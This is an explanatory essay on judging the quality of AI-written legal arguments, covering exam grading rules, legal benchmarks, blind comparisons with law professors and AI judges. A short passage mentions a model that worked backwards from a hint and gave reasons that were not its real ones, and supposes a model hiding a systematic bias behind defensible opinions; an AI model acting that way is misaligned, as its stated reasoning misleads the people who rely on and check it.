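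The unaided test does not show that AI eroded anyone's skill, because juniors in the AI group did about as well on average as those in the group without it. But only 24 juniors took the test, 7 of them in the group without AI. By a rough calculation, that leaves a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so there could have been a large gain or a large loss. Scores were also more spread out in the AI group. Some juniors may have learned from the assistant while others relied on it, but 24 people are too few to tell.

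Three months is also a short time in a legal career. Schwarcz still bans AI in his first-year classes because he thinks students must learn to question arguments themselves before they can question a model's, and because nobody has data on how years of AI use affect lawyers who start without that training.

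## Why a correct outcome is not enough: the standard for a legal argument

First-year law students learn to question arguments because the result alone is a poor guide to the quality of legal work. Two competent lawyers can reach opposite results on the same facts, so an examiner cannot grade a student just by comparing the conclusion with an answer key. German courts have developed detailed rules on how examiners must grade instead, and lawyers can apply much the same standard to a model's draft.

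### Defensible answers in German law exams

In a German law exam, students receive a set of facts and write a legal opinion on them, working through each question in much the same order as IRAC. Examiners grade the opinion from 0 to 18 points. Candidates can challenge their grades in court because exams of this kind control who may enter the profession, and so limit the freedom to choose an occupation, which the German constitution protects.

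*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, traces the main grading rules to decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court from April 1991. Under these rules, an examiner may not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible (*vertretbar*) and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. A court ruling published on Bavaria's official law portal (Gesetze Bayern, 2020) justifies this on the ground that some exam questions have no single answer that anyone can show to be right. Because examiners get some freedom in grading these questions, candidates must get matching freedom in answering them.

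Under the rule, examiners may not mark a defensible answer wrong, but one with thin arguments may still earn fewer points than a well-argued one. Courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but they mostly leave it to the examiner to judge how persuasive or well organised it was. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2018), the office that represents Bavaria in its administrative courts, describes this as the difference between disputes about the subject itself and judgements specific to grading.

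Examiners also may not deduct points twice for the same error. A wrong decision early in an opinion can make later steps wrong even when the candidate reasons correctly from it. Those later steps lose points only if they contain a new mistake.

These rules suit law because legislators and judges cannot foresee every dispute, and the cases that reach a court are unusually hard. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, an introduction to legal reasoning, Schauer (2009) points out that people tend to settle the easy disputes. In those that continue, both sides usually have some reason to think they can win, though groups such as prisoners have other reasons to appeal. Under a standard that accepted only one result, a competent lawyer would often be judged wrong for taking the other side.

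Experts disagree about the quality of arguments as well. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts. They had a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, the reliability of one professor's grades was only 0.58 (1 is perfect), but the reliability of all 17 professors' average was 0.96. So some legal arguments do seem to be better than others, but one reader's grade is a noisy measure of their quality.

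### One contract, argued well and badly

Suppose a moving company emails a bookshop owner on Monday, offering to move her stock for $6,000 and giving her until Friday to accept. On Wednesday she writes back, "Could you do it for $5,500?" She gets no reply, and on Thursday she accepts at $6,000. On Friday the company tells her it has found a better-paid job. She hires another mover for $7,500 and wants the extra $1,500 from the company. Did they have a contract?

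Under ordinary American contract law, they probably did. An offer ends if the other side rejects it or makes a counteroffer, but not if they merely ask about a better price.

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who took legal argument as a model for argument in general, divided arguments into parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The claim is the conclusion, and the data are the facts offered in support. The warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim. The rebuttal is an exception that would defeat the claim, and a careful writer raises and answers it. Here are two answers to the bookshop owner's question, divided into these parts.

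| Part | Sound answer | Sale-of-goods answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | There is probably a contract | There is a contract |
| Data | She asked about a lower price on Wednesday and accepted the original one on Thursday | The company made its offer in writing and gave her until Friday |
| Warrant | Accepting an open offer makes a contract, and a question about price does not close the offer | A merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer for goods open may not withdraw it early |
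| Rebuttal | A counteroffer would have ended the offer, but she asked a question and did not refuse the $6,000 | None |

The sale-of-goods answer relies on a real rule, section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted. A lawyer who looked up the citation would find it. But the rule covers the sale of goods, and moving books is a service. The answer reaches the right result but cites a rule that doesn't support it.

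A program that only identified the parts of an argument would not catch this. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) used language models to sort about 2.9 million sentences from American court opinions into facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusions and other. Both answers about the bookshop contain facts, a rule and a conclusion. The reader has to know what the rule in one of them covers to see that it does not apply.

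The difference matters when someone disagrees. The company's lawyer will say that the owner made a counteroffer on Wednesday. A lawyer with the sound answer has a reply ready and knows that the case depends on how a judge reads one short email. This helps the lawyer advise the owner, who might sensibly accept $1,000 to avoid the risk. A lawyer with the sale-of-goods answer has no warning of this objection and has to redo the research, perhaps in the middle of a hearing.

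The sound answer also helps the company's lawyer, because it shows what the two sides disagree about. He can look for decisions in which a question that named a price counted as a counteroffer, or decide that his client should pay. He could rebut the sale-of-goods answer in one sentence, by pointing out that this was not a sale of goods, but that would not settle whether the question was a counteroffer.

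A judge could adopt the sound answer almost unchanged if she agreed with its reading of the email. If she received only the sale-of-goods answer, she would have to find the right rule herself or decide against an owner who probably deserved to win.

Suppose that a student in an exam concludes that there was no contract, because naming $5,500 was a counteroffer. This answer is weaker than the sound one but arguably defensible, and it means the student never has to work out how much the company owes. Nagl uses a similar structure to show why such answers are hard to score. If the contract question carries 4 points and the damages question 6, grading out of 10 penalizes the student for not reaching the damages question, even though the answer is permissible. Grading out of 4 could give a short answer full marks. The examiner has to decide how to give both lines of argument a comparable chance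 to earn points.

If the student instead argued that there was no contract because nobody can accept an offer by email, that would be an error. Leaving out damages would follow from that error, so the examiner should not deduct marks separately for the omission.

Tests of AI may break both rules without anyone noticing. Nagl found no study that had checked whether an automatic grader of legal answers gives credit for defensible alternatives or counts a follow-on error only once. Counting follow-on errors repeatedly could be one reason why failures cluster in Legal Research Bench, because a model that gets the first step wrong may also miss every criterion that depends on it. A lawyer repairing the draft might then find that several missed criteria come from one research mistake, but still have a lot to rewrite.

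### Reasons apply to more than one case

If the judge in the bookshop case adopted the sale-of-goods answer, the owner would get her $1,500, but the decision would set a bad precedent for other people. Schauer explains why under the heading "Giving Reasons". A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. When a California court rejected a father's claim over a sand pile in which his son had suffocated, it explained why sand piles in general did not count as an "attractive nuisance" (a hazard likely to draw in children). Its explanation therefore also applied to sand piles outside the case.

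Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on the reason, so the court should normally follow it in later cases. A judge who applied the statute on goods to a moving company would have given a reason to apply it to accountants and dentists too. Courts sometimes abandon their reasons. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that kept homes from buyers of certain races, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's act when a court enforces it. It did not apply that reasoning to every racially restrictive will or contract. But a lawyer who wants a court to depart from its earlier reasoning starts at a disadvantage.

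In many countries judges also have a legal duty to give reasons. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights' *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* (2026) confirms that this requires national courts to give reasons for their decisions. They do not have to answer every argument in detail, as the Court repeated in a judgment on a complaint by an applicant named Vorobyova, but they must consider any argument that could decide the case, according to the Human Rights Guide's *Reasoned decision*. In the bookshop dispute, that would include the argument about the Wednesday email.

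The losing party is entitled to reasons, but not necessarily to proof that no other result was possible. *Permissive Justification* (2014), a law review article, defends a more permissive view than what it calls the "defeat model", which it rejects and in which only reasons strong enough to defeat the loser's can justify a judgment. The German exam rule is similar in that a candidate needs weighty reasons but does not have to show that every other answer is wrong.

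### Tests that scored only the label

For years, most tests of legal AI would have given the sound answer and the sale-of-goods answer the same score. LegalBench, a large 2023 collection of American legal tasks, consists mostly of questions with short, fixed answers, and CaseHOLD is multiple choice. A computer can mark such answers cheaply and without the disagreements between human graders.

According to Nagl, however, these formats measure something different from legal writing. In the law exam experiment by Choi and Schwarcz, help from GPT-4 raised students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essay results. On the bar exam, GPT-4 itself scored at about the 62nd percentile overall but only the 42nd on the essays.

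Outcome prediction leaves out even more, since the program receives a description of a case and predicts who won without giving any legal reasons. Researchers have often used cases from the European Court of Human Rights for this, because the court publishes its judgments in an online database.

In some of these experiments, programs got the right results by relying on irrelevant details. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a collection of about 11,000 cases to train a program to predict whether the court had found a human rights violation. The program was an older kind of language model that sorts texts but does not write them. Its F1 score, averaged over the two outcomes, was 81.2%. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the score fell to 51.2%, about the level of random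 guessing.

Paragraph numbers helped predict the outcome because of how earlier researchers had compiled the collection. About 2,600 of the roughly 7,000 training cases were complaints that the court had refused to examine, for instance because they arrived too late. The researchers labelled all of these "no violation". The facts came near the beginning of those documents, so their paragraph numbers were low. In the other cases the facts followed a section on procedure, so the numbers were higher. The program could therefore often get the answer right from the number at which the facts started.

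The program also relied on single words. The rejected complaints almost always began with a standard sentence that gave the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation, the program's prediction changed. Other irrelevant clues included the length of the text and the country the applicant was suing.

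Some of the fall to 51.2% may have occurred because the program had not been trained on text without paragraph numbers. The researchers later retrained it without the numbers and with a penalty for relying on length, country or suspicious words. It scored 81.5%, close to its original score. They also compared the paragraphs that most influenced each version with those that a legal expert considered relevant. In the test cases, 29.7% of the original program's paragraphs matched the expert's, hardly better than the 28.2% expected from choosing at random, compared with 34.5% for the retrained version.

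That comparison uses one expert and a small number of cases, and current language models are very different from the programs it tested. But it shows the weakness of scoring only labels. Two programs had nearly identical scores even though one relied more on irrelevant details, and neither gave much weight to what the expert thought important.

### PLawBench scores the reasoning separately

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 models on Chinese law with rubrics that 39 legal experts helped to write. Nearly half of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Of the 850 questions, 750 ask for a case analysis. Each analysis receives separate scores for its conclusion, account of the facts, reasoning and use of statutes. The reasoning earns credit only if its steps are in a correct logical order.

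All 24 models scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning. The table gives the percentage of available points for five of them.

| Model | Conclusion | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72.0% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9% | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5% | 62.8% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.8% | 34.5% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied on conclusions, but Claude scored about five points higher on reasoning, a difference that a test of conclusions alone would not have shown. The gap between conclusion and reasoning was 20 points for GPT-4o, from 2024, and between 4 and 10 points for the other four models. Newer models seem to have improved more in reasoning than in conclusions. The low scores for statutes are worrying for anyone who has to defend the draft, because models often reached a conclusion without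 citing the law that supports it. Shi and colleagues found that models left out central provisions, and that most of the six they examined closely also cited repealed ones.

These scores are averages over all answers, so the gap does not show how many answers were right for the wrong reason. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since stating a conclusion is simpler than setting out every step in order. Gemini 3.0 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers chose it after comparing its scores on a sample with human experts' scores, and the correlation on case analysis was 0.81. That makes the general pattern credible, but small differences between models are less certain. All the models in the table are about a year old or older.

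One of the published examples is close to the bookshop problem. A couple divorced so that they could buy one home and keep another that they rented from the state. They kept living together and later argued over lottery winnings. The model correctly concluded that each owned half, which earned all 10 points for that part of the answer. But it left out why they had divorced, considered only fraud when it should also have considered a serious misunderstanding over a disputed receipt, and didn't cite the article on dividing shared property. The answer got 49 of 80 points with the rubric, while an AI judge grading it without a rubric gave it 76.5.

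### Persuasive writing can be unsound

The 76.5 points show how easily a well-written answer can persuade a reader who has no list of what to look for. An argument is persuasive if it convinces its reader. It is sound if the facts are right, the rule applies to them, and the conclusion follows after the writer has dealt with serious objections. Good lawyers aim for both, but a text can easily be only one. The sale-of-goods answer might well persuade the bookshop owner, since it is confident and cites a real statute by number. The sound answer is more accurate, but its "probably" might make it less convincing to her.

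Even a detailed rubric may not prevent this. Nagl describes a Polish study in which models wrote three judgments for the exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement appeals. An AI judge given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90 out of 100. The committee scored them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens, but given the gap of at least 48 points, the committee and the AI judge were clearly measuring different things.

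Sound arguments can also fail to persuade. In a study of essays for the Thai bar exam, three human examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules left open. Of 26 AI judges, 22 graded at or near the majority's view and none reproduced the defensible minority view. Nagl cautions that the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer, not about a student's unusual solution. Still, a grader that follows the majority is poorly suited to applying a rule that protects defensible minority answers.

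Experts' preferences between two answers, and verdicts from AI judges that a skilful advocate can sway, are limited evidence that a legal argument is sound. They measure persuasion directly, but soundness only as far as the expert or AI judge checks the argument. A lawyer can test a draft by checking whether each rule in it covers the facts of the case, and then looking for the other side's best reply.

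### When the result may be enough

Courts often give no reasons for their decisions. Schauer notes that the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It normally turns down the rest without explanation. Trial judges rule on most motions and objections in a word or two, and American juries are usually not allowed to explain their verdicts. Even a judge's duty to give reasons has exceptions. *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, published by the London barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes an English judgment that exempts magistrates' decisions and many orders about legal costs. According to the Human Rights Guide, a decision to extend a deadline needs far less explanation than an order to pay damages.

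For many routine claims, the person involved also cares only about the result. If the tenant sends her landlord a badly argued letter and he returns the $1,800, she has what she wanted. A company that handles thousands of similar small debts might reasonably prefer a program that is right 99% of the time to one that is right 95% of the time but gives well-written reasons. Detailed reasons take time to write and read, and they limit a court's freedom in later cases, which is why Schauer thinks judges sometimes have good grounds for saying little.

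But someone has to know that a case is routine. The deposit dispute seems to require only counting 30 days, until someone asks whether a text message qualifies as writing. A reader who sees only the result can't tell that this question exists. Relying on results alone may therefore be safe where there is a long record of similar cases, the stakes are low and an affected person can easily get a full review. Otherwise, a short statement of the rule and the decisive fact takes little effort and lets someone notice that the case is unusual.

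A deeper objection is that judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones. The legal realists, a group of mainly American scholars, argued that judges often sense the right result first and then look for law to support it. Schauer (2008) writes that sophisticated lawyers now tend to regard citations as little more than decoration. The model in Anthropic's study did much the same as the realists' judges when it worked backwards from a hint. If human judges reason this way, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model.

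But a reason can be useful even if it was not the writer's original motive. The moving company's lawyer can check whether a rule about goods applies to a moving job without knowing what led anyone to cite it. Judges speak of decisions that "will not write", meaning they cannot find adequate legal support for a result they favoured. Schauer takes this as a sign that the result often comes first. It also suggests that having to write the reasons can sometimes stop a judge from reaching a result the law does not support.

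Hidden motives do more harm when they affect many cases in the same way. Suppose a model tended to favour companies over individuals for no legal reason, but could write a defensible opinion for either side. A lawyer who checked each draft separately might find nothing wrong, because the law allows either result in a close case. Detecting the bias would require giving the model many pairs of cases that differ only in who the parties are, and counting how often the result changes.

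## Blind comparisons of legal writing by professors and attorneys

A competent lawyer can often tell which of two opposite answers is better argued, even when both are defensible. Pairwise comparison relies on this ability. Readers pick the better of two answers, and researchers combine many such choices into a ranking. The method also allows a fair comparison of lawyers with models if readers don't know who wrote each answer.

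### Sixteen professors against two models

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, ran a blind comparison with 16 professors from 14 American law schools, who all teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors supplied questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about a particular case or statute, ten about a legal rule, and ten about the policy behind a rule. The other ten were hypotheticals, which require applying the law to invented facts. In one, A offers B a signed poster for $20 but insists that B accept in sky-writing over the city, and B sends a telegram instead.

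Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. They had about three minutes per answer and were to avoid looking anything up, as if a line of students were waiting. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM largely runs on the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro but retrieves passages from the casebook. The professors then compared anonymous answers side by side, never judging their own. They picked the answer they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed, and could flag any answer as harmful to learning.

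Over 2,918 comparisons, the models won an average of 75.33% of their contests with professors. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their contests against the models. All 16 professors preferred the models when judging, though one did so in only 56% of pairs. On average, judges flagged the models' answers as harmful 3.53% of the time and the professors' answers 12.06% of the time. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so those with the lowest rates did better than the models on this measure.

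Simple win rates can mislead if some contestants face harder opponents. The researchers therefore also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where *a* and *b* are their strengths. Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.1 gives the stronger side about 75%. On this scale Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

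The casebook did not help NotebookLM, which is odd because access to sources greatly improved every model in Legal Research Bench. Even on questions that the casebook answers, NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini. The casebook probably didn't help because first-year contract law consists of famous cases and rules, on which models are fairly reliable even without sources.

### Length, style and the professional standard

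Readers often favour longer and more fluent answers, so the researchers tried to limit that advantage. They told the models to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and up to 155 if the question needed it. They took these limits from sample answers the professors had written in an earlier stage. They also made the formatting more consistent, but kept openings such as praise for a good question, because the professors used them too.

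They then measured seven features of each answer, including its length, structure, readability and confidence of tone, and used these alone to predict how often it would win. Longer answers won more often, and answers that were easier to read won less often. The models still won more often than predicted, so these features do not fully explain their advantage. But the features are simple counts of words and sentence patterns, and none directly measures the typos or half-finished thoughts that a professor may leave when typing for three minutes.

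Gemini's win rate against professors varied little across the four types of question, from 74% on hypotheticals to 77% on questions about a case or statute.

In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and one of the researchers, says that AI met the "latent professional standard that lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments". This assumes that the professors share a standard rather than each following their own taste. To check, the researchers looked at how often two professors made the same choice between the same two answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague. The two professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypotheticals.

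Some of this agreement would occur without any shared standard, because nearly everyone favoured Gemini. Two judges who each picked Gemini on 74% of hypotheticals, and otherwise chose at random, would agree

0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 62%

of the time. Salinas and colleagues, who calculated their baseline separately for each pair of answers, found agreement well above it for every type of question. By the rougher calculation here, the evidence for a shared standard is good on policy questions and thin on hypotheticals, which are the closest to a lawyer's work.

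Sanga's claim is also broader than the question put to the professors, who were asked what they would give a first-year student. They had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, so much of the comparison was about explaining settled law. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and those from top-ranked schools were over-represented. Still, the result shows that a model can explain contract law to a beginner at least as well as most people who teach it can in three minutes.

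### From a 90-word answer to a brief

A short answer to a student involves no client file and no opponent who will reply. Writing a brief for the bookshop owner would mean finding the state's decisions on offers and price questions, quoting her Wednesday email exactly, and choosing which arguments to leave out. The brief would also be many times longer, and a model has more chances to make mistakes in a longer legal answer, as the all-pass results show.

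The time limit also favoured the models. A lawyer writing a brief has days and a legal database, and the models' lead might shrink or disappear if the professors had the same instead of working from memory. On the other hand, the professors judged models from August 2025. To rank newer ones, the researchers used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as a judge, after finding that it agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and placed every model above the professors' average.

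### Rubrics and pairs on real legal tasks

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lawyers recognise quality better with a rubric or by comparing drafts in pairs. The 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, judged longer and more realistic documents. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and rewriting an indemnity clause in the client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every draft, so the study did not compare models with people.

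That requires drafts whose quality is known in advance, so the researchers instructed the model to make each draft "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects at once: depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the resulting differences realistic. On each task, a participant received one draft from each level and either scored all three against an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs.

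For each task, the researchers combined the lawyers' judgments into a ranking of the three levels and compared it with the intended order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for three levels is

ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 4

where each *d* is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. The correct order gives 1. If the lawyers put "good" above "excellent", two of the differences are 1 and ρ is 0.5. A complete reversal gives −1, and random rankings average 0.

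Across the 30 tasks, pairwise comparison averaged 0.908 and rubric scoring averaged 0.150. Comparing two drafts also took less time than scoring one, with medians of 1.9 and 4.7 minutes.

The figure of 0.908 describes a group of lawyers, and a single lawyer does much worse. A single comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and one lawyer's rubric scores put two drafts in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Each pair of levels on each task had 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison had a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 93% of the time, an advantage that a partner choosing alone between two associates' drafts doesn't have.

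### How much of the preference was for length

The built-in quality levels have a serious flaw, because the draft meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A reader could have put almost every pair in the intended order just by picking the longer draft.

To see how much length mattered, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, after the model had rewritten the weaker draft in each pair to be longer than the excellent one. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

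The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*. If reversing the lengths reverses *L* and leaves *Q* unchanged, then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

so *L* is about 0.133 and *Q* about 0.070. Length accounts for roughly two thirds of the advantage, and with drafts of equal length the lawyers would have picked the excellent one about 57% of the time. The estimate for *Q* is imprecise, with a plausible range from under 1 percentage point to 13.

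Preferring a longer draft can be reasonable, because it may deal with exceptions that a shorter one omits. The rewritten drafts may also have been better than the originals. An excellent draft was typically twice as long as an intermediate one, so the new intermediate draft had to be about three times its old length. That left room for real analysis as well as padding, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

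The quality levels may have been unfair to rubrics as well. A rubric mostly measures whether a draft covers certain issues, whereas the model's instructions concerned general qualities such as nuance. Drafts from different levels received the same score on about three quarters of the criteria. If they covered the same issues, the equal scores were correct. Nagl objects that real answers differ in which issues they address, which rubrics capture, and that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers.

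The finding is therefore weaker than the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests, but it is still useful. Pairwise comparison seems to be a quick way to learn which drafts lawyers like, but a rubric is better for finding out what a draft has left out. A firm choosing between two models would want to know both, and could give its readers the rubric to use while they compare drafts.

### The Polish exam and the model that graded it

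Readers can also prefer a draft because they have missed its errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates, but also had a database of statutes and past rulings that the candidates lacked. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the judgments they wrote far too highly. The table compares its scores with the exam committee's.

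| Model | Total from committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o (of 100) | Use of legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee and GPT-4o gave the language of the two stronger texts similar scores, 7 and 8 points out of 10, but their assessments of the law differed. The judgments cited articles that do not exist or do not apply, and GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case did not contain. Claude's ruling reached a largely correct result, but its reasons contradicted each other. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the best text from that of Bielik, a small Polish model whose draft the committee considered hopeless.

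These models are now old, and a newer grader might catch more. But the models' age doesn't explain why the committee's members also thought at first that the texts were legally valid, and found the errors only on closer reading. The lawyers in JudgmentBench typically spent under two minutes comparing two long documents, which is probably too little time to notice that a cited article doesn't exist.

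### Telling readers who wrote a text

The Polish committee knew that models had written the judgments, because the exam questions were still confidential and the researchers could not arrange a blind test. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, measured how much such knowledge can matter. They showed 33 lawyers and 42 law students two one-page documents in which a debtor acknowledges a debt under Czech law. People had written both, but they labelled one as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted, and swapped the labels for about half of the participants.

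The documents averaged 4.69 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 75 participants, 35 gave the document with the human label a higher score, 7 gave it a lower one, and the rest scored the two equally. Lawyers seemed less affected by the label than students, but that difference could be due to chance. Length had an effect here too. Although both documents met the legal requirements, 34 participants considered the longer one (about 250 words) more correct, while 9 favored the shorter one (about 200 words).

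The label's effect, about half a point, is 12% of the distance from the lowest score to the highest. A penalty of that size would not explain why the Polish committee's totals were 51 to 77 points below GPT-4o's, and a nonexistent article is wrong whether a person or a model cites it. But the label could easily decide the result when scores are closer. A judge may also read a filing more sceptically if it has to disclose that its author used AI, as the Ninth Circuit now requires of one firm.

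### Claude answers the justices

*Automating oral argument* describes how Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, tested Claude Opus 4 on *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued there in October 2024. He gave the model the briefs, key precedents and a few tips, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He used other software to voice the answers in an imitation of his own speech. In July 2025 he concluded that robot lawyers would be above-average Supreme Court advocates and that courts should allow them.

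Oral argument suits a model better than most legal work because other people have already selected the relevant material. Law Society Journal's *The humanity in justice and the limits of automated advocacy* (2025) describes Unikowsky's case as one in which the model is given the briefs and the record and must answer clearly, completely and quickly. The article replies that models mimic rather than reason, and that a lawyer's real work is to identify what matters in a confused dispute. The first objection is hard to reconcile with how well models now handle unfamiliar legal problems. The second is a fair criticism of the test's scope, much like Lou and Shin's objection to exam questions that present the facts already in order.

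Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call the result striking and many of the answers plausible, but note that the audio needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. The test was also not blind, and Unikowsky was comparing the model with himself in a single case. Justices ask follow-up questions, and Claude was given the ones that Unikowsky's answers had prompted, so nobody could press it on a weak answer of its own.

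Other advocates use models to prepare. Neal Katyal, who argued the 2025 tariffs case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, said in a TED talk that he had trained an AI on 25 years of the justices' questions. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) quotes his claim that it predicted "the contours of the very argument I would face". Any good lawyer can foresee many of the questions in a major case, so we can't tell how impressive this is without a list of the predictions that failed.

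### Are experienced lawyers still better at briefs?

In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Moskovitz (2026) accepts that AI can write well-researched and logically organised appeal briefs. But he argues that experienced appellate lawyers are still better at strategy, persuasion and anticipating the human factors that can influence a judge. He directs a team of former appellate judges and court research attorneys that handles appeals, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but also colleagues who know how judges read briefs.

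The claim about strategy is plausible, but these experiments do little to test it because the professors' questions did not call for strategic decisions. In the bookshop case, for example, a lawyer might leave out a weak second argument because it would distract from the Wednesday email, or advise the owner to settle before filing anything. The claim about persuasion is more doubtful, because the professors preferred the models' explanations. However, persuading a teacher that an answer would help a student is much easier than persuading a judge to overturn a decision.

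Neither large experiment compared a lawyer's full brief with a model's. The professors competed with the models only in short answers, and the JudgmentBench lawyers read long documents all written by one model. A direct test of Moskovitz's claim would give former appellate judges unsigned briefs of similar length for the same side of the same appeal, and enough time to check the authorities. Counting which briefs won in real cases would be a poor substitute because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a strong brief can lose because of bad facts, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side.

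## Simulated cases in which AI judges hear AI advocates

A real court can't decide the same appeal twice with different lawyers, so it is hard to tell how much a ruling depends on who argued the case. Language models make that experiment possible. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models argue 15 real appeals before other models acting as judges, in about 24,000 trials.

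The real judges had disagreed in all 15 appeals, which Suttle and Lillis took as a sign that competent lawyers could defend either result. Five appeals came from the US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

### How one trial works

OpenAI's o1 first summarised each appeal and stated its central legal question. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which differ in skill, then acted as advocates. Each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side from the facts and the question alone, then five more per side also using a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

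The bookshop dispute can stand in for one of the appeals. In one trial, GPT-5.1 argues for the owner and GPT-4o for the moving company. The judge model receives the facts, the question of whether the Wednesday email was a counteroffer, and the two arguments in random order. Its instructions are to work out step by step which side should win, using its own knowledge of the law as well, and to put only the winner's name on the last line. In another trial, the advocates swap sides. If the judge model finds for the owner both times, the choice of advocate did not affect the result. If it finds for GPT-5.1's client both times, the choice of advocate probably decided the case.

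Suttle and Lillis sent every prompt to 20 AI judges, most of them models run at two levels of reasoning. The models ranged from the leading commercial ones of late 2025 to small ones that a court could run on its own computers. In a few trials, the name on the last line of the judge's response seemed to contradict the reasoning above it.

### Measuring persuadability

Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a given pair of advocates as

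*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won and *n* is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 wins 85 of 116 trials against GPT-4o, *p* is (85 − 31) / 232, or about 0.23. This is the distance between GPT-5.1's win rate of 73% and the 50% expected from a judge that ignored the arguments, since each advocate represents either side at random.

Suppose a judge decides a share *x* of cases for the better advocate and the rest on its own view of the law. The better advocate will be on the winning side in about half of the remaining cases, so its overall win rate is 0.5 + *x*/2. A win rate of 73% then implies that the choice of advocate decided about 46% of the cases.

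The measure has two weaknesses. First, a judge that decided by coin toss would score around 0.04 on average, not 0, with about 100 trials per pair, because one advocate nearly always finishes slightly ahead by luck. Second, the "stronger" advocate is the one that won more often before that judge, and its arguments were not necessarily sounder.

### How often the stronger advocate won

All 20 judges favoured some advocates more than chance would explain. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of trials, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90%.

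The table shows seven of the judges. The two win-rate columns come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the real lawyers' arguments. The other columns come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

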